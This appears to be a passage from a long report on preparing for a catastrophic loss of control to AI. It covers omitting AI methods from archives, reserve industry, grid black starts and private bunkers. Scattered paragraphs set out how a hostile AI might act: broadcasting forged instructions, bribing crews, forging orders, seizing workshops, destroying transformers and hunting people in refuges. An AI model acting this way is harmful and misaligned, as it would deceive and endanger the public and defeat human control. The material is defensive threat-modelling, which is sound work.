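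The evidence comes from nearly 50 interviews with current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and from the history of several weapons programmes. In 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later, Los Alamos, the laboratory he directed, had a technical staff of about 3,000.

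Written designs did not save later atomic bomb programmes much work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Britain's attempt to copy it took five years, even though more than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium, so these times do not measure the difficulty of design alone.

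MacKenzie gives three reasons not to rely on forgetting:

- People know that the bomb works. France took encouragement from Britain's first test, and China's test in 1964 showed poorer countries that they might succeed too.
- Related industries keep some of the skills alive, such as the handling of uranium in nuclear power plants.
- A crude weapon might need much less skill than the elaborate ones that governments chose to build.

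All three apply to AI. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would know that machines could become capable enough to defeat people, the software industry would train people in most of the necessary skills, and even a crude system might be dangerous.

There is also evidence that small groups can recover a design from public knowledge. In the 1960s, a weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons tried to design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus, the aim was to find out whether such a group could produce a credible design. The physicists produced one in about two and a half years, although they did not have to build the bomb.

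AI code may be easier to copy than a bomb because a program contains every instruction the computer will carry out, so survivors with the right hardware could run it before they understood it. A bomb blueprint leaves out many of the skills workers need to cast explosives without cracks.

### Are algorithms or chips slower to rebuild?

The most expensive part of the first atomic bomb was the fissile material. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity in 1945 than Canada had generated during the whole Second World War. AI has a similar bottleneck in chips. If survivors would take much longer to rebuild chip factories than to rediscover the algorithms, leaving the algorithms out of the archive would do little to delay advanced AI.

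The history of computing suggests that chips are slower to develop. Engineers made the first integrated circuits in 1958, and an industrial world economy took about half a century to get from those to the graphics cards that made modern neural networks practical. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light to print their patterns. Researchers began work on this technique in the 1980s, and factories first used it in volume around 2019.

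The algorithms, by contrast, often existed before the hardware needed to make full use of them. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 used much the same principles, but was trained on far more data, using two graphics cards for five or six days.

Withholding AI methods has not worked for long when hardware is available. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse. By August, two recent graduates had trained a similar model with about $50,000 worth of rented computing power. OpenAI released the full version that November.

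However, better algorithms can also make up for worse chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that improved methods halve the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Five years of such progress would cut the requirement by a factor of

2^(60 ÷ 8) ≈ 180

Chips that doubled in performance every two years would take about 15 years to match the gain from the last five years of AI methods. Omitting those methods could therefore delay survivors by up to about 15 years. In practice the delay would be shorter, because survivors would rediscover some of the methods.

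The effect also depends on what survives the catastrophe.

| What survives | What limits the next advanced AI | What omission would add |
|---|---|---|
| Most people, chips and software, as after a shutdown | Power, networks and political decisions | Almost nothing, since many people still know the methods |
| A few people who soon reopen a data centre | Skilled staff and electricity | Little, since the same building may hold the code and trained models |
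| Working chips that people find decades later, after the disks have failed | Knowledge of the methods | Perhaps many years |
| No usable chips | The chip industry | Perhaps a few years at the end of a very long recovery |

Leaving this information out helps most in the third case, where chips survive but the people who understood them and the software stored nearby do not. That could happen after an engineered pandemic, but it seems much less likely than a recovery in which knowledge of AI survives or the chip industry has to start again.

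The time needed to rebuild the chip industry might protect people better than leaving documents out of an archive. MacKenzie expects that a country trying to recreate nuclear weapons would take so long that inspectors could discover the effort before it succeeded. Advanced chip factories are large and rely on rare equipment, so a future government could use them to control AI development. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats disarmament as dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions, of which written knowledge is only one part.

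### Rules for dangerous biology

Biologists have tried both omission and staged release. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reported changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the full methods or the list of mutations.

The plan failed within months. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that governments could not quickly set up a system for sharing the missing details only with people who needed them. Those details could also help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and supported publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

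Staged release worked better in a smaller case. In 2013 scientists in California described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no known antitoxin worked against it. Other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence was published. Staged release succeeded because the original scientists had a clear condition for publishing and were still there to judge whether it had been met.

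An archive for distant readers would have no such judges. Its makers could seal the AI material until a certain date, but people might not be ready by then. They could instead store it on a medium that only an advanced society can read, such as Microsoft's glass plates. But any society with the cameras and computers to read the glass would already be close to building AI, and it might still lack institutions that could control it.

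Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit failed, made the article famous and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A student then found a secret 1956 weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Readers of an archive with an obvious gap where machine learning should be would similarly infer that the missing subject was powerful. Hiding the gap would require false histories of computing, and survivors who noticed them might stop trusting the medical pages too.

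### Warnings for people 10,000 years from now

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores radioactive waste from nuclear weapons work in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. The US government wanted to protect the site from accidental digging for 10,000 years.

Planners first had to imagine the people who might one day break into buried nuclear waste. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how four teams of four experts outlined possible future societies, because no experiment or model could determine what those societies would be like. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, examines how people might break in accidentally, as a basis for designing the warnings.

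A separate panel then designed the markers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* begins with two principles: the site must be marked, and the messages must be truthful and informative. The panel also recommended communicating in several ways, including languages, pictures and scientific diagrams, with both simple and detailed messages. It wanted the markers made from materials that nobody would bother to recycle, and an international effort to preserve knowledge of where waste is buried.

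The reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Leaving the New Mexico site unmarked would not keep people away, because the region has oil and gas and a future company might drill there without knowing about the waste. Researchers might likewise rediscover neural networks without knowing that an earlier civilisation had lost control of them. They would be more like the accidental drillers than deliberate intruders, because they would intend to build AI but not to lose control of it.

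The comparison is weaker in two ways. Buried waste has little value, while AI could offer cures, wealth and military power, so people would have stronger reasons to ignore a warning. Also, a marker in the desert stands where the danger is, but people could build AI anywhere, so a warning about it would have to spread through schoolbooks and many copies of the archive.

### Choosing for people nobody can ask

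Leaving out instructions for building advanced AI takes a decision away from survivors, who will live with the results and cannot be consulted. They may face a disease that only AI could help them cure, or an enemy who has rediscovered AI without them. A supporter of omission can reply that archivists also decide for survivors by including the instructions, and that a second loss of control could remove all their choices. But survivors who have a frank account of AI can still decide to ban it, and they can prepare for its return, which they could not do if they knew nothing about it.

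An archive should probably keep statistics, computing and basic electronics, add a plain history of AI and its dangers, and leave out recent instructions for training powerful models. Those instructions would barely help early recovery, and omitting them is the only part of the policy that might still delay the return of advanced AI. The archive should include safety research even when it reveals some methods, since most of the older methods are already on film in Svalbard.

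The most useful warning would explain how the loss of control happened, which signs people missed and what stopped the AI. No archivist can write that beforehand, so survivors would have to add it. The LessWrong proposal includes kits that would let communities keep adding to the archive long after a collapse. Even a cheap cache could hold blank acid-free paper, durable ink and a written request that whoever opens it record what happened.

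## Reserve industry off the network and the people to run it

A printed manual is useful only if a working machine is nearby and someone can run it. Planners can keep a reserve of machines, power supplies and materials off the network in three ways, and each needs a trained crew.

| Arrangement | In normal times | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The machine runs, but no network reaches it | Remote attack | Its own computer can still fail or contain bad software |
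| Manual operation | Computers run the machine, but people can take over by hand | Loss of the computers or the network | It needs more staff, who must stay in practice |
| Physical storage | The machine stands switched off in a depot | Remote attack, loss of the network and wear from use | It decays and goes out of date, and nobody practises on it |

These arrangements don't replace one another. If nobody can turn the valves by hand, an air-gapped factory will still stop when its control computer fails.

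### Stores of tools and locomotives

After the Second World War, the United States kept some of its war industry for the next emergency under the National Industrial Reserve Act of 1948. In March 1977 the Department of Defense still had 131 industrial facilities, according to GAO's *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities* (1978).

One part of the system, the National Industrial Equipment Reserve, had 11,400 tools at the end of 1972. Most were lathes, grinders and milling machines from the 1940s and early 1950s. In a 1973 letter to Congress, GAO, the federal audit agency, reported that about 7,900 of the tools were on loan to 394 schools and the other 3,500 were in storage. The schools looked after the tools they borrowed. The budget for testing, repairing and preserving the tools was $572,000 a year, or about $163 for each stored tool.

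The armed forces used this reserve during the Vietnam War. From 1964 to 1968, the department withdrew 1,190 pieces, all from storage, that had cost about $28 million. The school programme ended in late 1972 for lack of money, when 40 schools were still waiting for tools that officials had approved.

Newer tools went into a separate general reserve, which aged badly. By the end of 1983 it held 14,500 pieces averaging well over 25 years old. At the largest depot, 74 per cent of the equipment needed repair to reach full capacity, according to GAO's *DLA's Restructuring of the Industrial Plant Equipment General Reserve* (1984). Repairs often took between 9 and 22 months, partly because some makers of spare parts had gone out of business. A 1981 review by the agency in charge estimated that repairing and delivering the tools in a mobilisation would take at least three to five years. The armed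 forces had never worked out which tools they would need, so the reserve's managers guessed from what the forces had used in 1968.

A delay of three to five years would make a reserve almost useless after a power or network shutdown. Lending tools to schools seems a better model, because the tools stay in use and students learn to work with them. But GAO did not compare the condition of the loaned and stored tools, so this advantage is plausible but unproven.

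A reserve may also be unfinished when the emergency comes. Before the Second World War, the United States planned to spend $100 million on a stockpile of strategic materials such as rubber and tin. It had bought only $54 million worth when the war began, according to the National Academies.

Sweden, Finland and the Soviet Union kept withdrawn steam locomotives in case a war cut off electricity or imported oil. Swedish State Railways put its ten E10 locomotives, built in 1947, into the reserve, where some stayed until 1990. The story that Britain kept a similar reserve is a persistent myth among railway enthusiasts.

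Steam locomotives need coal depots, water supplies and workshops along the line, and railways mostly dismantled these when they gave up steam. Boilers corrode even in storage, and the number of trained crews fell every year. A reserve of machines therefore has to include whatever the machines depend on.

### Three cyberattacks

In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that American officials attribute to Russia, spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. There it wiped about 150 domain controllers, the servers that determine which users can reach which systems (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Maersk had set these servers up to restore one another and had no plan for losing them all at once.

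One copy survived because a power cut had disconnected the company's office in Ghana. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. The company estimated the total cost at $250 million to $300 million.

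Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, gave a slightly different account in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. He placed the surviving backup in Lagos, Nigeria, and said the company had been lucky. He also said companies need offline backups and a routine for checking that they work.

The 150 controllers failed together because they shared a network, so a single disconnected copy was more useful than all the others. The 20 shelters had the same weakness, since one leak could expose them all.

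Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, suffered a ransomware attack in March 2019. Production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants while others switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Hydro said four of its business areas kept production close to normal with "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The extrusion business, which shapes aluminium into parts, suffered most. The attack cost the company about 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million.

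Most of the factories could keep running during the ransomware attack because their production equipment was not directly connected to the company's main IT system. But they could not have run for long without customer lists and order books, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, published by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. Staff took reference manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired colleagues. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes a plant where the manager set up old computers from storage to print orders, and salespeople carried the printouts to workers on the factory floor.

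On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian power distribution companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes operators watching the cursors move across their screens by themselves. The attackers also ruined the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, and flooded a call centre with calls. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely.

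SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) notes that only a small share of Ukraine's electricity users lost power. It also suggests that the three companies were attractive targets because they had automated so much of their networks.

Offline equipment or manual work saved all three operations, but the rest of the world was still working. Maersk used commercial flights, outside consultants and WhatsApp, and the Hydro manager bought most of the printers and paper in a local shop. After a worldwide network shutdown, companies would have to rely on supplies like printers and paper that they had stored beforehand.

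### Restarting a dead grid

Ukraine's engineers could restore power by closing breakers because the national grid was still running. If a whole grid shuts down, operators have to restart it without outside electricity, which is called a black start.

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they produce any. A black start, which restarts a grid without outside power, begins at a station that can start alone, often a hydroelectric plant with a battery or a small diesel generator. Operators use its power to start a larger station. They then connect customers in small blocks and join the restored areas once their alternating currents are in step.

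The blocks have to be small because the generators slow down when demand exceeds supply. The initial change in frequency is

df/dt = −ΔP·f₀ ÷ (2HS)

ΔP is the extra demand, f₀ is the normal frequency and S is the capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply full output. If 100 megawatts of generators with an H of 4 seconds are running at 50 hertz, connecting 5 megawatts of demand makes the frequency fall by about 0.3 hertz a second until the turbines respond. Connecting 20 megawatts makes it fall by 1.25 hertz a second, and within two seconds it could reach a level at which many generators disconnect to protect themselves, which would black out the grid again.

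Operators also have limited time, because the batteries that work a substation's breakers may last only a few hours to about a day. When power returns after a long blackout, fridges and heaters all switch on together, so each block of customers draws more power than usual.

Power from neighbouring grids has often made it easier to restart a grid after a blackout. When South Australia lost power in September 2016, both generators hired for a black start failed, and operators restored the grid with power from the neighbouring state of Victoria. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids failed in April 2025, Spain restored its main network in about 16 hours using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. If many countries shut down their grids to stop an AI, they might have no neighbour able to supply power.

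The computers that control the grid may need restarting too. *Cyberstrike Workshop Overview*, from trainers of electricity companies' staff, calls rebuilding them from bare machines a "cyber blackstart". After an AI attack, the software for rebuilding them should come from copies that engineers locked away well before the attack.

A planned shutdown would be easier to reverse than an accidental blackout. Operators could charge the batteries, send crews to the substations and get the hydroelectric plants ready beforehand. They could also choose which areas to reconnect and leave data centres without power. But any copies of the AI hidden on household devices could run again once power returned to those homes.

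### Making spare parts

Equipment in reserve industry will wear out over the years, so planners need to know how much of it the industry can make for itself. Engineers call this share "closure". In a 1980 NASA study of a self-copying factory on the Moon, the designers thought it could make more than 90 per cent of its own mass, while the parts that were hardest to make would come from Earth.

This makes self-sufficiency look easier than it is. Suppose a workshop has 500 tonnes of machinery and 5 per cent of it wears out each year, so it needs 25 tonnes of replacement parts annually. With 95 per cent closure, only 1.25 tonnes a year would have to come from elsewhere, and 25 stored tonnes would last 20 years.

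But a machine can stop because one small part is missing. If a workshop has a 98 per cent chance of being able to make any given part, its chance of making all the parts of a machine with 200 different ones is

0.98^200 ≈ 2 per cent

The missing parts would probably be bearings, seals, motors and control electronics. They weigh little, so a reserve could store many of them cheaply instead of whole machines.

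In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. The model he copied had about 400 parts. His version cost nearly £1,200 and lasted about five seconds when he connected it to the mains. RepRap, a project to design a 3D printer that prints its own parts, did better by not trying to make every part. Early models printed about half of their parts, not counting nuts and bolts, and users bought the motors and electronics.

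The most ambitious attempt at a small industrial base is Open Source Ecology, which the physicist Marcin Jakubowski started on a farm in Missouri. He set out to publish free designs for 50 machines that a village could build, including a tractor, a brick press and a furnace. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites the project's blueprints as similar to the instructions that survivors would need.

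By 2014, more than ten years after it began, the project had built prototypes of only 12 of its 50 planned machines and fully documented four. Its tractors and presses use steel, engines and hydraulic pumps from ordinary suppliers. The designs could help survivors who can salvage such parts, but they do not show that a village can do without an industrial economy.

### Working without industry

Denkenberger and two of his co-authors work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation that studies how to keep people alive when normal farming or industry fails. Most examples in their paper involve solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and cyberattacks, but they note that people might also cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. They judge that stockpiling industrial goods would cost much more than preparing to live without them for a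 time.

Communication comes first, because people need to hear quickly that there is a plan. Denkenberger and colleagues propose ten large shortwave radio stations that can reach across oceans, and 4,000 smaller receivers connected to a laptop and a printer, all with backup power. They estimate the cost at $5 million. About 80 per cent of the world's people would live within 40 km of a receiver, a day's journey without motor vehicles. Later messages could also travel on horseback or by heliograph, which signals with reflected sunlight.

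The printed instructions would cover making water safe, keeping warm, building wood-burning stoves, making hand tools from scrap and adapting cars so that cattle or horses can pull them. Wheeled vehicles take little effort to pull, and the animals can eat plants that people cannot.

Some engines could run on wood gas, a mixture of carbon monoxide, hydrogen and other gases that forms when wood burns with too little air. Several hundred thousand vehicles in Europe ran on it during the Second World War, when petrol was scarce. About 3 kg of wood replaces a litre of petrol, so wood gas would suit essential lorries and pumps better than ordinary traffic.

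Farming without industry would produce about 1.3 dry tonnes of food per hectare a year, or about 1.95 billion tonnes on the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. At the 0.6 kg per person per day in the earlier rice example, that would feed 8.9 billion people, only slightly more than the present population, and leave little for waste, seed or animals. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest planting more land and favouring high-yield crops such as potatoes and lentils. Moving food to cities would still be difficult, and their plans include moving some people closer to farms.

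Many of these ideas have not been tried, and Denkenberger and colleagues want untrained people to test the instructions. After a loss of control, an AI with access to a transmitter could also broadcast false instructions in a familiar official's voice. Governments could guard against this by giving each receiving station a sealed list of single-use code words beforehand.

### Keeping people in practice

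Seldom-used equipment is dangerous or useless if its operators have forgotten how to run it. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of skill loss and found that, after more than a year without practice, the average person performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than straight after training. If performance is normally distributed, that is worse than about 92 per cent of newly trained people. The loss varied between tasks, and most of the studies covered simpler work than running a power station.

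The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was far more accurate. It restored a few hours of teaching in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. This was easy to do because the navy still had instruments, textbooks and people who knew the method.

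AI may make other skills fade faster. A 2025 study looked at doctors in four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the fall.

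In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, while those without one averaged 67 per cent. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster. The experiment tested how well people learn a new skill, and it did not include plant operators. But if operators behave similarly, a country that used AI to run its waterworks and grids would lose its manual skills as its need for them grew.

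Regular drills could slow the decline. North American electricity rules require companies to test black-start generators at least once every three years and to train the field staff who would switch equipment during a restart. In 2018 DARPA had engineers restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, off Long Island, while a team of hackers kept attacking it.

Drills cost far less than new equipment. Two paid drill days a year for 10,000 operators, at an assumed $400 a day each, would cost $8 million a year. The drills would also reveal valves that no longer turn and instructions that no longer match the machine. Lists of retired staff, printed and updated every year, would cost even less, and Hydro's experience suggests they would be useful.

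### Seizure, bribery and sabotage

An air gap blocks only attacks that come through a network. An AI with robots or human helpers could seize a workshop, bribe the crew or forge an order to hand over the keys. Attackers have also crossed air gaps, for instance with infected memory sticks. NotPetya entered companies through updates to software they trusted, so a reserve that accepts software updates would be exposed in the same way.

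A capable AI would also prepare for people switching to manual control. The attackers in Ukraine probably gained access as early as May 2014, about 19 months before the blackout, and used what they learned to slow the response. They did little lasting damage to the grid itself. An AI that burned out large transformers would cause a much longer blackout, since replacing them can take months or years and manual switching would not help. The best protection would be spare transformers, but they are too large to hide and easy to destroy.

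Reserve industry would add almost nothing against a hostile AI with its own factories, because the AI could capture the machines and use them. After an engineered pandemic, survivors would find plenty of abandoned lathes and generators but few people who could run them, so training people would matter more than storing machines.

Like other recovery caches, the reserve would help most after people had deliberately shut down power or networks, because most skilled workers would still be alive. The reserve would only have to keep water, food and essential power going until people could safely restore the rest.

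Much of this reserve would be ordinary plants that can run by hand, with a stock of small parts and a clean copy of the control software in a safe. The newest plants may be the hardest to prepare because some have no hand controls, and adding them brings the owner no benefit in a normal year. Governments would probably have to require hand controls, as Switzerland and Finland require shelters.

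## Private bunkers and who gets a place

No government is known to have built a refuge against a loss of control to AI. Some wealthy people, including a few who lead AI companies, have prepared private refuges for catastrophes in general. Press reports on these often mix planning records with gossip, so the quality of the evidence varies widely between cases.

### What is known about technologists' bunkers

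The best-documented case is Meta head Mark Zuckerberg's estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. According to NDTV, planning documents obtained by WIRED showed an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet (460 square metres). A tunnel connects it to the main houses, and the plans included an escape hatch and a concrete-filled metal door. The estate would also have its own water and food. Mother Jones (2026) puts the shelter at 4,500 square feet, and Exame (2026) gives nearly the same size and counts seven bedrooms. Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter", according to *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025), and says it is not a doomsday bunker.

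Public records also show that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only 12 days there. In 2022 the authorities refused him permission to build a lodge for 24 guests, partly sunk into a hillside near Wanaka, because it would spoil a protected landscape. NDTV warns that stories of a vast secret complex go beyond the evidence. More recently, Schurter wrote in *Techmilliardär Peter Thiel flüchtet vor dem Weltuntergang* that Thiel had moved to Argentina.

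The main evidence about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is his own statements. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. His other plan was to fly to New Zealand with Thiel. At a Wall Street Journal conference in 2023 he said that he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, and that none of this would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks) went wrong. Exame quotes a later description of reinforced concrete basements. The film *Artificial* shows him walking through a shelter lined with guns, but NDTV found no credible evidence that he owns one.

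In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to people who were present. The journalist Karen Hao reported the remark in her book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 90 current and former employees. According to Fortune (2025), he expected governments to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. The bunker would have protected the scientists from other people, and entry would have been optional. Nothing suggests that OpenAI built it.

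In 2017, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told The New Yorker that he thought more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance". Hoffman was well connected, but this was a guess, and it counted quiet houses abroad as well as bunkers, so it is little evidence of how many billionaires have built bunkers.

Der Spiegel returned to the subject in its cover story of 27 November 2026, which calls several technology leaders "artificial intelligence dictators". According to UA.News' *Tech Billionaires Are Shaping a New World Order*, the story is mainly about their political power. A fuller summary, Ziua News' *Der Spiegel* (2026), mentions only two preparations for catastrophe, Zuckerberg's shelter and Altman's supplies, both publicly known years earlier.

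Exame lists AI as one of several motives for private bunkers, along with war, climate disasters, unrest and fear of a popular backlash against the rich. Bunker makers told one consultancy that demand had jumped by up to 1,000 per cent during some conflicts, which suggests that many buyers are thinking of war.

### Would the owners survive and help anyone?

The Kauai shelter and the Wanaka lodge would be easy for a capable AI to find, since journalists learned of both from planning records. Owners can do little about this afterwards, because land titles and building permits would remain even if they deleted their online presence. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff says the founder of a successful social media platform told him he was deleting every trace of himself from the internet. The founder also avoided posting criticism of AI, in case a future system held it against him. Abgottspon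 (2026), in *I miliardari della tecnologia costruiscono bunker, per paura delle loro stesse creazioni*, reports that Rushkoff replied that an all-knowing AI would hardly need explicit posts to work out what somebody thought.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody goes further, arguing that a single record of a hiding place would be enough for an AI to find and kill the people inside. This is Beckstead's overkill case, and Altman's comment in 2023 suggests that he would agree. The essay's other argument applies more widely. Owners depend on specialists to repair the air filters and grow the food, and those specialists may not be there after a collapse.

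A private estate would do better in a power shutdown or under an AI that ignored remote groups. Its owner could probably live for some months on stored food and a private water supply. But a lodge for 24 guests has room for less than a quarter of the 100 people Hanson and Matheny had in mind, and the guests would be there because they knew the owner.

The land around a private bunker may be more useful than the bunker. Zuckerberg's estate on Kauai covers nearly 1,000 hectares, according to Kommersant's *Бункерный синдром охватил богачей*. If all of it were average cropland, farming without industry would yield about 1,300 tonnes of food a year, enough for about 5,900 people, or 8 per cent of Kauai's population. Much of it is probably less suitable. A household with a few dozen staff could not work so much land by hand, so the estate would need its neighbours' labour, and they would need its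 food.

Rushkoff makes a similar argument about the owners' safety. He says a few very wealthy men invited him to a desert resort and asked how they could keep control of their guards once money was worthless. They had considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and using robots. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff advises treating the guards as friends now, and recalls that the men rolled their eyes. He does not name the men, so nobody can check the story, but the problem exists even if the story is untrue, because guards who can no longer be paid could take anything else the owner might offer them.

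Robot guards could be the worst choice in a loss of control because the AI might be able to command them, even though they look like a solution in a nuclear war. Kommersant, citing the Financial Times, reports that participants in a refuge project in the Andean foothills of Argentina have discussed installing AI computers that would keep working without the internet. An offline system would be harder to attack, but residents would still have to trust whoever trained it.

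Neighbours are also a danger. Rushkoff says in Vesti.bg's *Оцеляването на най-богатите* that preparing for a crisis is a team sport, because neighbours who are not going to survive will drag the owner out of his bunker. Guns might hold off a crowd for a while, but over several years an owner would be safer in a district where most people had enough to eat.

Some companies sell places to many buyers. Vivos, an American company, runs a site in South Dakota with 575 bunkers, each for 10 to 24 people. At full capacity it would hold between 5,750 and 13,800 people, far more than any proposed refuge, and some would happen to be doctors and mechanics. SAFE, another American company, has announced an underground club for 625 members at a cost of $300 million, or $480,000 each, which is hundreds of times the Swiss fee for a shelter place. Selling places one at a time does not produce a crew that has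 trained together, and advertising makes the site's location public.

### Protecting oneself from a risk one helps to create

Buying safety is not wrong in itself. People insure their houses and move away from rivers that flood, and few would blame a nuclear engineer for keeping iodine tablets at home. AI developers may sincerely believe that somebody will build advanced AI regardless of what they do, and that their own company will be more careful than others.

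The objection to a developer's private refuge is about who carries the risk. In 1972 the American legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people may fairly expose one another to risks they share, as drivers on the same road do, but that someone who imposes a much greater risk on others than they impose on him owes compensation to those he injures. A developer with a private refuge exposes everybody to a danger and reduces his own share of it, like a factory owner who lives upwind of his chimney. However, the developer's main duty would be to reduce the danger or to obtain the public's consent to it, and giving up the refuge would do neither.

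Fletcher's remedy of compensation does not work here, because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. A developer would have to pay in advance, for example by funding food reserves or paper manuals for the towns around his estate.

How unfair the bunker is also depends on whether it works. If Altman is right that no structure would help once AGI went wrong, an owner faces almost the same worst outcome as everyone else. He gains an advantage mainly in milder disasters, such as a long blackout that people impose to stop an AI. Shared supplies would also do the most good in those disasters.

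An executive who privately prepared for a danger while telling the public it was negligible would be deceiving people. That charge doesn't fit Altman, who listed his supplies in a magazine and in 2023 signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rushkoff asks whether a society should let people with such dark expectations lead it. One could answer that leaders who take the danger seriously are better than leaders who don't, as long as having a private refuge doesn't make them careless.

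### The shelter door in 1961

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when President Kennedy urged families to prepare for nuclear war, Americans faced the question of whether a family with a fallout shelter could use force to keep the neighbours out. Time magazine reported in August that some owners planned to, including a Texan who had stocked his shelter with guns.

L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics, defended them in the Catholic magazine *America* that September. He argued that people have a right to defend their lives and that parents owe their first duty to their own families. Those already inside a shelter could therefore treat anyone who tried to break in as an attacker and drive them off by whatever means worked.

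Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called it immoral to shut neighbours out of a private shelter. He said the people most needed after an attack would be the least likely to build a shelter with no room for a neighbour. This matters for recovery too, because a shelter that selects for ruthlessness may save people who are bad at working together, though nobody has tested whether it does.

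The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained to President Kennedy that a draft government pamphlet on shelters was written for families who could afford houses with gardens and abandoned people in crowded cities. Officials soon put more effort into public shelters, and over the following years they marked basements as shelters and stocked them with crackers.

McHugh's argument is strongest when one more person would endanger everyone inside. In an engineered pandemic that spreads unnoticed, for example, a single infected neighbour could kill the whole group. The argument is weaker after a power shutdown, when a neighbour brings no infection and may know how to repair the pump.

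### Hardin's lifeboat

In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), the ecologist Garrett Hardin defended exclusion on a much larger scale, arguing against food aid and immigration. He compared rich countries to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, surrounded by 100 swimmers. Taking everyone would sink the boat, while taking ten would use up its margin of safety and require somebody to choose the ten. Hardin would admit nobody, and he told passengers who felt guilty that they could give up their own seats.

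The biologists William Murdoch and Allan Oaten replied in 1975 that the boats are not separate, since rich countries' trade and policies affect how poor ones live. They added that birth rates tend to fall as people become more secure, so help does not simply increase the population. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued the same year that if a lifeboat has enough for everyone, people who withhold food from a passenger kill him without justification. If it doesn't, she wrote, some deaths are unavoidable, but the people aboard still have to justify how they choose who dies.

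In a refuge, the answer to O'Neill's question depends on the supply. The 219 tonnes of rice that would feed 100 people for ten years would feed 110 people for nine years or 200 people for five. Food therefore rarely forces a choice about whom to admit on the first day, and people who expected a danger to last two years could admit many more. Air is closer to Hardin's boat. If the machines that remove carbon dioxide can serve only 100 people, another 100 would soon make the air dangerous for everyone. Builders who oversize those machines could let more people in later, but this would add to power use and heat.

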